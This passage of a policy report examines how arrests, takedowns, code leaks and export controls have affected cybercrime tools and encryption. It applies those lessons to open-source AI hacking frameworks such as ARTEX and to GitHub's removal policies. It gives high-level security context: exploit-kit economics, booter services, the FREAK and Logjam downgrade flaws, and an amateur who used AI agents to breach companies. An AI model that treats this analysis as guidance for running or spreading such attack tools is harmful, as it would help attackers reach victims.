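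Customers could choose how much of the work to do themselves. A licence for Phoenix, a rival kit, cost $2,200, and the buyer had to find a server. Blackhole's author also rented out ready-made servers for up to $500 a month, including updates and support. Other sellers infected the computers themselves, so a customer only had to supply the malware.

Krebs on Security (2013) reported that Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. A thousand customers paying the usual $500 to $700 a month would have brought in at least ten times as much, so the 1,000 probably includes everyone who had ever rented the kit, with perhaps 100 paying at any one time.

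### What the arrest changed

Russian police arrested Paunch and a dozen other people in early October 2013, and in April 2016 a court sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony (Krebs on Security (2016)). The arrest quickly reduced use of his Blackhole exploit kit, which Cisco Talos last saw in large numbers on 9 October, before it fell almost to zero. The copies still running carried exploits about a week and a half old, and Paunch had updated them more often than that. SecurityWeek's *Blackhole Exploit Kit Use Falls Off After Arrest* reported that spam campaigns using the kit had not recovered two weeks after news of the arrest.

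Microsoft's figures make the arrest look less important, because Blackhole had already lost most of its reach when police acted. The share of computers on which Microsoft's security software detected the kit fell from 0.88% in the first quarter of 2013 to 0.17% in the third, before the arrest, and stayed at 0.17% in the fourth. The software may also have detected parts of the kit that remained on hacked websites after the service stopped, which could reconcile these figures with the Talos data.

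Blackhole's customers didn't all move straight to another kit. Talos saw a rival called Sweet Orange grow by 214% shortly after the arrest, but it had disappeared by about 17 October, and use of several other kits hardly changed. The trade in exploit kits survived, as experts had predicted that month (Lemos, 2013, *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators*). One of Paunch's former partners announced a $450,000 budget for exploits for a new kit, more than double the previous sum. By early 2016, a kit called Angler was infecting around 100,000 machines a month, according to a Microsoft post republished by Vulners. Angler vanished that June, reportedly because of further arrests in Russia, and other kits took its place.

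Arresting the people who maintained a kit disrupted it much more than blocking its web addresses did. Grier and colleagues found that domains hosting exploits lasted a median of 2.5 hours, and sellers and customers had set up their business to keep replacing them.

### How long police action suppressed booters

Booters, also called stressers, are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Many customers seem to be young gamers attacking one another, and few try hard to hide. When police redirected visitors from seized booter sites to a warning page, only about 2% of visits came through public proxies and none through the anonymity network Tor. Booters are therefore unusually good evidence about non-expert users, and researchers can count the attacks.

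In 2019 Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used these counts to estimate the effects of police action. Their main data came from decoy machines that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. They fitted a model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b × t + season + c₁D₁ + … + c₅D₅

The term b measures the underlying growth, about 1% a week, and the seasonal terms allow for patterns such as school holidays. Each D equals 1 in the weeks when an event seemed to be suppressing attacks and 0 otherwise, and each c gives the size of that effect. For the FBI's action in December 2018, c was −0.393. Since e to the power of −0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were about 32% below the expected level.

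The last column below multiplies each fall by its length, to show roughly how many ordinary weeks' worth of attacks it prevented.

| Event | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the vDOS booter | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
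| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of an author of Mirai, and other events | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

By this measure, the most effective step was closing a forum section where booters advertised. The forum's owner shut it after a phone call with an FBI agent. The booters kept running, but new customers had more trouble finding or comparing them. Taking down the largest booter prevented much less. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led that operation, more than doubled for about four weeks, probably in revenge.

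The model probably makes the effects look more certain than they are. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched them with events in the news. Some of these falls might have had other causes, especially in October 2018, when several things happened at once. Attacks did not fall comparably after other well-publicised cases, such as the sentencing of the Titaniumstresser booter's operator in April 2017.

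A cheaper measure has somewhat better evidence, because attacks on UK targets can be compared with attacks on US targets. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent only a few thousand pounds on Google adverts warning British users who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets, which had been rising throughout 2017, stopped growing, while attacks on US targets rose faster than before. Growth in the UK resumed within a few months of the campaign's end.

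A much larger crackdown began in December 2022, when police seized the sites of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of them returned under new addresses, in a median of 19 hours. In a second wave in May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back.

| | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 |
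|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on number of attacks | Fell 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No significant change |

After the first wave, booters that returned on new sites attracted 80–90% less traffic than before, presumably because many customers didn't know where to find them. Yet the total number of attacks recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small booters picked up much of the remaining demand. The six weeks may also overstate the effect of the seizures, since attacks often decline around Christmas without any.

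So the action caused a short delay, and repeating it didn't make the delay longer. The 23 operators who never came back may have been the least committed, which would explain why the second wave achieved so little. The change in attitudes may have lasted longer. Vu and colleagues found that forum users were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, and far fewer thought booters were legal.

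### What happened after malware code leaked

Leaked code has no operator to arrest or central server to seize. Mirai, the best-documented case, took over badly secured devices such as internet cameras and joined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one controller. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* describes how it crippled several high-profile services in September 2016, when only its creators had the code.

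On 30 September one of Mirai's creators published its code on HackForums, apparently fearing arrest and wanting an innocent explanation for having it. Police pressure can therefore lead to a tool controlled by a few people becoming available for anyone to copy. Three weeks later a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and interrupted access to Twitter, PayPal, Reddit and Netflix.

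*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that Mirai infected 600,000 devices at its peak, about two months after the release of its source code. Copying limited the damage in one way, because the variants competed for the same vulnerable devices and a new botnet could often grow only by taking machines from another. Still, the paper concluded that techniques simple enough for novices could now capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

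The leaks of Zeus, Babuk and LockBit followed a similar pattern. Zeus was malware that stole banking details. Babuk and LockBit were ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The leaked LockBit program was a "builder", which lets users produce customised copies of the ransomware without programming.

| Code | Release | First known reuse | Known variants | Largest known scale |
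|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | May 2011 | Within about three months | No reliable count | Over 5 million people affected by one variant, Citadel |
| Mirai | 30 September 2016 | Within three weeks | 33 sets of control servers with no shared infrastructure | 600,000 devices |
| Babuk | Builder in June 2021, full code in September 2021 | By October 2021 | At least ten ransomware families | Unknown |
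| LockBit 3.0 builder | September 2022 | Within about a week | 312 distinct samples by August 2023 | Unknown |

These counts measure different things, so they can't show which leak did the most harm. For example, each ransomware family is usually the work of a separate group, while one person with LockBit's builder could produce dozens of samples in an afternoon. The time to first reuse is easier to compare. It fell from months for Zeus to about a week for LockBit, perhaps because using a builder takes much less skill than working with source code. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, though, and the first gang known to have reused LockBit's builder already knew how to extort companies.

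Kaspersky found that many of the LockBit samples used the builder's default settings with few changes. This could mean that the users had little skill, or that they were skilled but in a hurry. When the National Crime Agency and its partners seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, they disrupted the gang's business but couldn't recall the leaked builder, which had been circulating for 17 months.

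Developers also turn leaked code into paid services. Citadel's developers built it from Zeus, then sold it with updates and customer support. According to Krebs on Security, most of Blackhole's customers used the kit to spread Zeus and Citadel, so they were renting a way to deliver malware they had copied or bought. After Paunch's arrest, they lost the delivery method but still had the malware.

### What criminals could buy and what they still had to do

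*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) tested how close the market had come to selling everything needed for cybercrime, so that a novice would need only money. It broke common criminal schemes into parts, then searched for each part in six years of sales data from eight anonymous online markets, from Silk Road to AlphaBay.

Most parts were for sale somewhere, but the choice was narrow and sales were often modest. Services for cashing out, or turning stolen accounts and data into usable money, had the most listings and the highest revenue. This suggests that criminals particularly wanted help after the break-in. Total sales came to at least $15 million between 2011 and 2017, and nearly half of that was retail, such as hacked Netflix accounts sold for personal use.

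TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don't simply buy their technology off the shelf* contrasts these results with the common fear of a "cybercrime IKEA", where anyone can assemble an attack from standard parts. The Dutch trade publication Computable reports that aspiring criminals seldom bought such parts on these markets and faced considerable obstacles when they tried, partly because some parts were not for sale.

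However, the study covers only part of the trade. Its data include roughly $8 million in sales to other criminals over six years, while Russian police estimated that Paunch's group alone had earned about $2.3 million. Blackhole's sellers found customers on hacking forums, where long-term relationships and customer support are easier to maintain than on a market for anonymous one-off purchases. The data may therefore omit the complex services that help novices most.

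A few versatile sellers accounted for most of the turnover on the anonymous markets. Delta, TU Delft's newspaper, reports that van Wegberg would focus police work on them. That is a plausible control point, but detectives can usually identify a seller only after the seller makes a mistake.

Running a service also involves a lot of dull work, such as keeping servers online, replacing the ones that hosting companies shut down, and answering customers' complaints. Collier and colleagues describe managing booters' servers as "tedious and low-status" and suggest that police should target the people who do it. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton, Hutchings and Thomas, 2020) argues that boredom and burnout push people out of these jobs. Leaked code doesn't remove the work. A person who copies Mirai must still run control servers and defend the botnet against rivals, and a ransomware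 attacker must still negotiate with victims and collect the money. This is probably one reason why not everyone who downloads leaked code becomes a successful criminal.

### Which route do AI hacking frameworks follow?

ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI spread mainly as copied code. Their developers published them openly, and users run their own copies. The Mirai and LockBit cases suggest that arresting a developer, or persuading one to stop, would have little effect on copies already in circulation.

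Unlike Mirai, the frameworks need an AI model. An attacker who uses a hosted model copies the framework but rents the model, much like someone who already had Zeus and rented Blackhole. The model's provider can close the attacker's account, although the booter record suggests that customers soon switch to an alternative if one exists. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no provider that can cut them off.

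Two limits on older malware may also be weaker for agents. Blackhole faded quickly once nobody refreshed its exploits. An abandoned copy of an AI hacking framework will need some repairs too, but its user can connect a newer model and may end up with a more capable tool than the author released. Agents can also do some of the tedious technical work. The amateur who breached 14 companies left most of it to Claude and Codex. They helped less with making money from the stolen data, the step earlier criminals were most willing to pay for.

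Paid editions could restore some control. If the seller runs the framework on its own servers, it can close a customer's account, and police can use its records to find customers, as they did after seizing Webstresser. If customers download the software, criminals may pirate it, as they did with Cobalt Strike. ThreatBook withdrew the free version of CyberStrikeAI, which gives it control over future releases, but any paid edition would have to compete with the 1,300 forks that users had already made.

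A service built for criminals would most resemble Blackhole. It could reach novices sooner than free code does, because the seller would handle the setup and maintenance that deter many of them. Police would also have an operator to arrest, though the operator might publish the code first, as Mirai's did.

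## What did export controls on cryptography stop?

US export controls on cryptography did little to keep strong encryption from determined foreigners in the 1990s, but they probably delayed its everyday use by several years. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The controls are one of the few cases of a government seriously trying to slow the spread of lawful software. Officials had an advantage that police lack against malware kits, because the most popular encryption products came from a few large American companies with strong reasons to obey the law.

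### What the rules restricted

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cryptographic equipment were governments, and the United States classed the equipment as a munition (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2000). An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study Congress requested, explains that the department could take as long as it liked and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods were much easier on companies, because Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad.

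The council identified two aims behind the controls. Officials wanted to delay the worldwide spread and use of strong cryptography, and to examine and influence commercial products, which they could do because exporters had to ask permission. No law limited what encryption Americans could use at home, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the Clinton administration used the export process to steer companies towards "key recovery", a design in which a third party holds a spare key for the authorities.

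The rules covered not only finished encryption programs but also products with no encryption, if users could plug in their own. Under the 1999 rules, releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States could count as an "export", according to *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (Denning and Baugh, 1999). Banking products could use strong encryption, and products that only checked a user's identity were exempt, but many companies didn't know about the exemptions or didn't trust them. One company told the council that it had removed all cryptography from a product, including the exempt part.

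| Date | Change in the rules |
|---|---|
| Before 1983 | The State Department licenses every export individually |
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys qualifies for the easier Commerce rules |
| 1996 | Commerce takes over most cryptographic exports |
| 1997–1998 | Companies can export 56-bit products quite freely if they promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | The rules for 56-bit products loosen further |
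| January 2000 | Most retail products need only a one-time review, whatever their key length |

The reform of 2000 loosened the controls without abolishing them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) states that the government kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". But people who published free source code now only had to notify the bureau. Diffie and Landau attribute the change partly to the internet, which created demand for encryption, and partly to open-source software, which had no single manufacturer to hold responsible. Congress was also close to voting on a bill with a similar effect.

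### What a 40-bit limit meant

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit key that protected a test order to Netscape's online shop. A mailing-list user, That Whispering Wolf (1995), in *SSL message broken*, reposted his announcement. Doligez had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, which together tried about 850,000 keys a second. They found the right one in eight days, after searching a little more than half the possibilities. At that speed, the time needed to try every key is:

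time in seconds = 2ⁿ / 850,000

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

The last figure is nearly a million billion times the age of the universe. Even computers a billion times faster would need almost a million times the age of the universe, so a well-designed 128-bit system is safe from this kind of search.

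The weaker keys soon became cheap to break. In January 1996 a student at MIT repeated Doligez's feat in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The government loosened the rules for 56-bit products two months later, but Diffie and Landau write that users had come to expect 128 bits by then.

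Diffie and Landau also say a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in a month or so in 1992. That seems too fast, because the quickest single workstation on Doligez's list, three years later, would have needed over a year to try every key. But a government agency could afford many machines. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits, and the number was probably a political compromise.

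### PGP, printed code and the courts

In 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. PGP used much longer keys than the export rules allowed, and a federal grand jury investigated for over a year before the government dropped the case without explanation.

MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government never tried to stop the book or claimed that it could restrict code printed on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt a working program from it. The law therefore delayed that version for as long as it took to scan and correct the pages.

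Two court cases tested whether the government could still restrict the same code in electronic form. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online without asking for a licence. He won in a district court and again in 1999 before a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court. The majority held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. But the court withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the 1999 ruling set no precedent.

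Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, asked to export a textbook chapter that contained encryption code. The Commerce Department told him he could send the printed chapter abroad but needed a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code makes computers do things, so the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial reason and doesn't restrict more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules.

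Neither case established a general right to publish software. Both concerned source code, which people write and read, so compiled programs have weaker protection. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question, and after the government relaxed the controls in 2000, the courts no longer needed to settle it.

### What people could get abroad

Opponents of the controls often cited surveys of foreign encryption products. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated a database that two of them had helped build since 1993. They asked for information on specialist mailing lists, searched the web and read trade publications. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of the products used one of five stronger alternatives to the 56-bit standard.

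Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise, mostly by asking readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter and by searching websites and app stores. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including 304 from the United States and 15 of unknown origin. That leaves 546 products known to come from other countries, which is the number to compare with 805.

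| | 1999 survey | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the United States | 805 | 546 |
| Countries outside the United States | 35 | 54 |
| Companies or other suppliers outside the United States | 512, including distributors | 374 |

The lower number in 2016 doesn't mean encryption had become harder to get. Few products appear in both surveys, and neither team claimed to have found everything. By 2016 almost all the software could be downloaded, while many of the 1999 products were available only by mail order. Schneier and colleagues think fewer separate products existed because users who could download software no longer needed a local supplier.

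The surveys show that foreigners had alternatives, but Schneier and colleagues go further and say the 1999 count showed that the controls "did nothing" to reduce availability. A count taken while the controls were in force can't show how many products would have existed without them. American companies might have sold more abroad, or foreign companies might have developed fewer products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, helped fund the 1999 survey. This is a reason for caution about the survey's policy conclusions, but probably not about its list of products, which others could check.

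Some of the restrictions were easy to get around. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, writes that foreigners could easily defeat the location checks on downloads of browsers with strong encryption, or use free encryption code written outside the United States. American companies, including RSA Security, hired foreign developers to write encryption software because importing it was easier than exporting it.

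### Did the controls delay everyday use?

Encryption software could be widely available without being widely used. In 1996 the National Research Council guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had the technical skill to download it. That was enough to support the claim that the controls had failed, but it was far fewer than the number of computer users. Most people used whatever their browser or email program provided by default.

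On balance, the council thought that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of cryptography worldwide. It reasoned that the rules clearly limited sales of American encryption products abroad, that American companies accounted for over half of the world's information technology sales, and that very few foreign companies had filled the gap with general-purpose software that had encryption built in. A government study published that January had found no such foreign software. The long lists of foreign products do not contradict this, because most of those products were separate tools that a user had to find, install and persuade other people to use.

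The intelligence agencies made a similar case. Their supporters pointed out that much of the traffic the agencies intercepted was unencrypted. Even weak encryption would have been a problem for the agencies if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, but if everyone does, the agencies have to store far more messages and can't tell which ones matter. The controls could therefore help the agencies even if they didn't stop any spies from using PGP.

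Lack of interest may have mattered more than the controls, since the council noted that few Americans used encryption either, although no law stopped them. But the United States is a poor comparison group, because the controls also affected products sold there. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and it was expensive to make a strong version for home and a weak one for export. Froomkin, in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, also concluded that export control probably slowed the spread of cryptography inside the United States. Diffie and Landau accept that domestic demand was too low to justify the cost of two versions, so the rules and the lack of interest seem to have reinforced each other.

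Some users cared enough about strong encryption to get around the export controls. German banks couldn't get it in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers, so they paid a new company called Brokat for software that added it. According to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, Brokat won half of the European internet banking market within about four years. But a customer who used the same browser to send private messages would usually have stayed with the weak encryption.

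Export controls probably delayed strong encryption in browsers by no more than about five years, since encrypted browsing began around 1995 and the controls mostly ended in 2000. People who kept old software waited longer. Phones are weaker evidence of a delay. Apple made strong encryption of most stored data the default on iPhones only in 2014, and controls that had mostly ended 14 years earlier can't explain much of that wait.

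By the test this report uses, the controls failed against major powers, which developed their own cryptography, and against individuals willing to install a separate program. They probably delayed encryption by a few years for people who relied on defaults. No study has measured that delay directly, and it could be much shorter than five years if most of these people would have gone without encryption anyway.

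### FREAK and Logjam

The controls also caused harm long after the government relaxed them. A browser and a website start each connection by selecting a type of encryption. In the 1990s, software designers added weak "export" options so that American websites could connect with foreign browsers. Many websites still accepted these options in 2015, although modern browsers never requested them.

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could change the browser's request so that the website supplied a weak 512-bit key, the longest that exportable software could use for this step. (This type of key must be much longer than the type in the table above to give the same security.) Bugs in several major browsers made them accept the weak key. Green reports that breaking one took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing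 power. Many servers reused the same key until they restarted, so an attacker who broke it once could read many connections.

A second flaw, Logjam, became public in May. It affected another way of agreeing on keys and came from the protocol's design, so it worked against all modern browsers. For *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week on calculations for each of two widely shared prime numbers. They could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. Of the popular websites at risk, 92% used one of those two primes.

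The table combines their scans with those of Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who tracked FREAK daily.

| Servers for encrypted websites | FREAK, 3 March 2015 | FREAK, about a week later | Logjam, before fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| All servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | No figure |

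The Logjam figure of 3.4% is uncertain, because Adrian and colleagues also give 4.9% for servers with trusted certificates that accepted the weak option. Email was more exposed, and on the website that announced the flaw, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) reported that 14.8% of servers using the main protocol for passing on email were vulnerable.

These percentages count servers that would accept weak encryption, and nobody knows how many people, if any, were attacked. The controls weren't the only cause, since FREAK also required a browser bug and website operators had 15 years to turn off the old options. But the weak options existed only because of the export rules. Adrian (2016) argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the rules damaged the design of these protocols badly enough to harm people with modern software.

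The FREAK weakness was neglected for much longer than it took to repair. Most of the servers at risk seem to have belonged to a few content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that host copies of other organisations' websites. When these networks removed the weak option, the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates fell by more than four-fifths in about a week. The vulnerable share barely changed among the most popular domains, where many different operators had to act.

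### How well does this history apply to AI agents?

Schneier and colleagues, like Green, used the history of cryptography to argue against government backdoors in encryption. They expected "smart criminals" to switch to foreign products while everyone else had weaker security. That argument applies much better to some parts of an AI agent than to others.

Agent frameworks are the closest match to PGP because they are mostly source code, which people can easily copy or rewrite. A US export rule would not restrict tools from other countries, such as ARTEX. The reasoning in *Bernstein* and *Junger* would protect a framework's source code more naturally than any other part of an agent, although *Junger* leaves the government room to regulate what the code does.

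Unreleased model weights differ from encryption software because nobody can reproduce a trained model without the data and computing power to train it, whereas a programmer could write an encryption program from a published algorithm. Weights are also much larger. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill over 600 million printed pages of 3,000 characters each, though an ordinary 100-megabit connection could download it in about a day. Hardware can be a bigger obstacle, because nobody can download the advanced AI chips whose export the United States now controls. The speech argument is also weaker for weights, because they are numbers produced by training, and people don't write or read them as they do source code.

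The export controls on cryptography had whatever effect they did because a few American companies chose the defaults for most of the world. Agents are similar in that nearly all the prominent ones rely on models from three American companies. But foreign substitutes for those models, such as the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2, are much better than foreign substitutes for American cryptography were in 1996.

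Defaults should also matter less to attackers than they did to people who wanted privacy. Installing PGP was of little use for email until the recipients installed it too, whereas an attacker can use an AI hacking framework without the victim installing anything. But a novice attacker who depends on a hosted product is more like a browser user of the 1990s, because the provider decides what the product will do.

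The biggest difference is how a delay affects ordinary users. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so the controls left ordinary users exposed, while the governments whose messages American intelligence most wanted to read could protect themselves. A control on AI hacking frameworks with the same uneven effect would do little about state-linked groups but could hold back novices for a time. An intelligence agency would gain little from that, but it would help a school or small business whose most likely attacker is an amateur, provided its own security testers could still get the tools.

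## Can code hosts stop a tool once it is published?

Code hosts such as GitHub can rarely stop a tool that people have already copied. They can make it harder for casual users to find, and they have more power over software that keeps fetching updates from one place. AI hacking frameworks don't have to fetch updates that way, so the withdrawal of ARTEX in October 2026 had little chance of stopping the tool.

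On 8 October, ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, took the framework off GitHub. *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere* (Cox, 2026) reports that Autumn-27 called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and said that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no more updates. Somebody put an English translation on GitHub the same day, so the withdrawal caused almost no delay for anyone willing to look for a copy.

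### What the console counts show

Three organisations have published counts of exposed ARTEX consoles. Lazzaroni reported the count from Censys, and the FBI included a slightly higher one in an alert that Salina Post reproduced. The largest, reported in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), comes from the security company Intezer, which searched data from internet crawls by another company, Validin.

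| Source | Period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 4 November | 1,465 | Hosts, forming about 815 deployments that look distinct |
| FBI, using Censys data | Early November | Over 1,600 | Consoles |
| Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | Internet addresses seen at any time |
| Intezer | Last week of that period | About 4,200 | Internet addresses seen that week |

Intezer's total is much higher partly because it covers months rather than one day and counts a console again each time the console changes address. If Intezer's total overstates the number of separate deployments by the same ratio as Censys's host count, the 8,427 addresses represent about 4,700 deployments.

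Of those addresses, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. The Hacker News concludes that the withdrawal backfired, but the data can't show that, because nobody knows how many consoles would have appeared if Autumn-27 had left the code up. ARTEX was already growing fast. Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, but 831 had appeared by 8 October, so roughly 790 must have appeared from the start of September, an average of about 150 a week.

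Suppose that growth was exponential, starting from 10 new consoles a week on 1 September:

new consoles after t weeks = 10 × (e^(g × t) − 1) / g

For this to equal 790 after 5.3 weeks, g must be about 0.78, so the weekly number doubled about every six days. At that rate, it would have reached about 600 by the day of the withdrawal and passed 1,300 a week later. The actual number after the withdrawal was between 900 and 1,300 a week, so on this projection Autumn-27 slowed ARTEX. That conclusion is as unreliable as the opposite one, because exponential growth always ends and could have ended in October anyway.

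Publicity is another plausible cause of the increase, since security companies and the FBI published warnings about ARTEX in the weeks around the withdrawal. The withdrawal itself may also have drawn attention to the tool. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, the English translation was gaining a new fork about every two minutes. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, around ten times the FBI's estimate for the original.

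Better detection probably explains less of the rise, at least in Intezer's data, because Intezer used the same method for the whole period. But Validin's crawls could have covered more of the internet in later months.

Many of the new consoles belong to researchers and legitimate testers, who had good reason to install ARTEX once it was in the news. The median console stayed reachable for only eight days, which could reflect people trying the tool and giving up, or attackers changing servers. Of all the consoles, 1,458 (17%) stayed reachable for at least 30 days, though those that first appeared after 25 October could not have done so before the count ended.

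The English translation may also matter less than its popularity on GitHub suggests. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% had a Chinese interface and 19% an English one. Most people running ARTEX had evidently found another copy or saved the original before it disappeared.

### Why the copies stayed online

Autumn-27 could remove only the original repository, not other people's forks. It probably had no copyright claim against the fork owners either, because an open-source licence normally lets people keep and share their copies. The ARTEX case shows what a developer can do alone, but GitHub could have done much more.

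ThreatBook had no more success in withdrawing CyberStrikeAI. When it discontinued the framework in November, it announced that it had "permanently removed" the project from GitHub and similar sites. But the project already had over 1,300 forks, and The Hacker News found that independent ones were still accessible on 30 November. Nobody has published weekly console counts for CyberStrikeAI, so it is too early to tell whether its spread slowed.

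Some of the people sharing ARTEX have refused to stop. *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) takes its title from one distributor's answer. Distributors usually argue that the code is already everywhere, as Cox's other headline puts it. This is reasonable for any single copy, since removing it would leave plenty of others. But every distributor can make the same argument, so all the copies stay up unless the host removes them together.

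GitHub's rules give it little reason to stop a published tool. They grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Attackers were already breaking into Exchange servers around the world, and GitHub removed the code within hours. Microsoft owns GitHub and had already released a patch, so critics accused GitHub of treating its owner's products differently. That June, after a public consultation, GitHub adopted its current policy of tolerating dual-use code.

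The exception for widespread abuse applies only when attackers use GitHub itself to deliver code during a campaign. Even then, GitHub usually makes people log in to see the content and removes it only as a last resort. The exception fits ARTEX poorly because an attacker can download it once and run it elsewhere, without using GitHub in the attack. There is no sign that GitHub had changed these rules by early December 2026.

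Copies of a tool distributed by strangers can be unsafe to run. The Hacker News has reported on an ARTEX package with a backdoor, which gives someone else hidden access to the computer running it. ThreatBook warned people to question the safety of CyberStrikeAI forks. Backdoors are a serious risk for legitimate testers, whose machines may hold clients' passwords and network details. They may also deter some criminals, especially novices who can't inspect the code, but a backdoor in a criminal's copy could pass the victims' data to a second criminal.

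GitHub can be slow to remove even plainly malicious software. In Successful Software's *Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026), a developer describes reporting a fake version of his program on 31 August. A colleague scanned the fake for viruses and got many malware warnings, but it was still online on 24 September.

### What happens when a host removes every fork

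GitHub removes copies much more readily when it receives a copyright complaint, because US law protects it from liability for users' infringements only if it acts on valid notices. If a project has more than 100 forks (copies, each stored in its own repository) and the complaint alleges that most of them infringe in the same way, GitHub can apply the complaint to the whole network of forks. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) describes how the games company Take-Two complained about more than 2,900 forks and GitHub acted against the entire network.

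The target was an unofficial effort to run a leaked console version of *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PCs, according to IBTimes UK's *GTA 6 Hackers Humiliate Rockstar as AI Modders Get Game Running* (2026). The table compares it with three other removals: Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocked paid features in a gaming app (Van der Sar, *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*); the software behind Movix, an illegal streaming site (Van der Sar, *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns*); and youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos.

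| Project | Repositories affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| youtube-dl, October 2020 | 18 | GitHub restored it after 24 days |
| Wand-Enhancer | About 102,000 | The original stayed up without four files, and its developer retired it |
| *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PC, November 2026 | 3,007 | GitHub removed about 7,100 repositories of a similar project a week later |
| Movix | 38 in the latest round | A fresh copy stayed online and received updates |

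GitHub can remove thousands of forks at once, but whether this ends a project seems to depend a lot on its maintainers. Wand-Enhancer's developer gave up and pointed users to another program. Somebody kept updating Movix even though a French rights-holders' group had a court order and repeatedly asked GitHub to ban a user linked to the updates. ARTEX may be more like Movix. The security company ReversingLabs has analysed 184 builds of it from 11 forks, so other people are adapting the code without Autumn-27.

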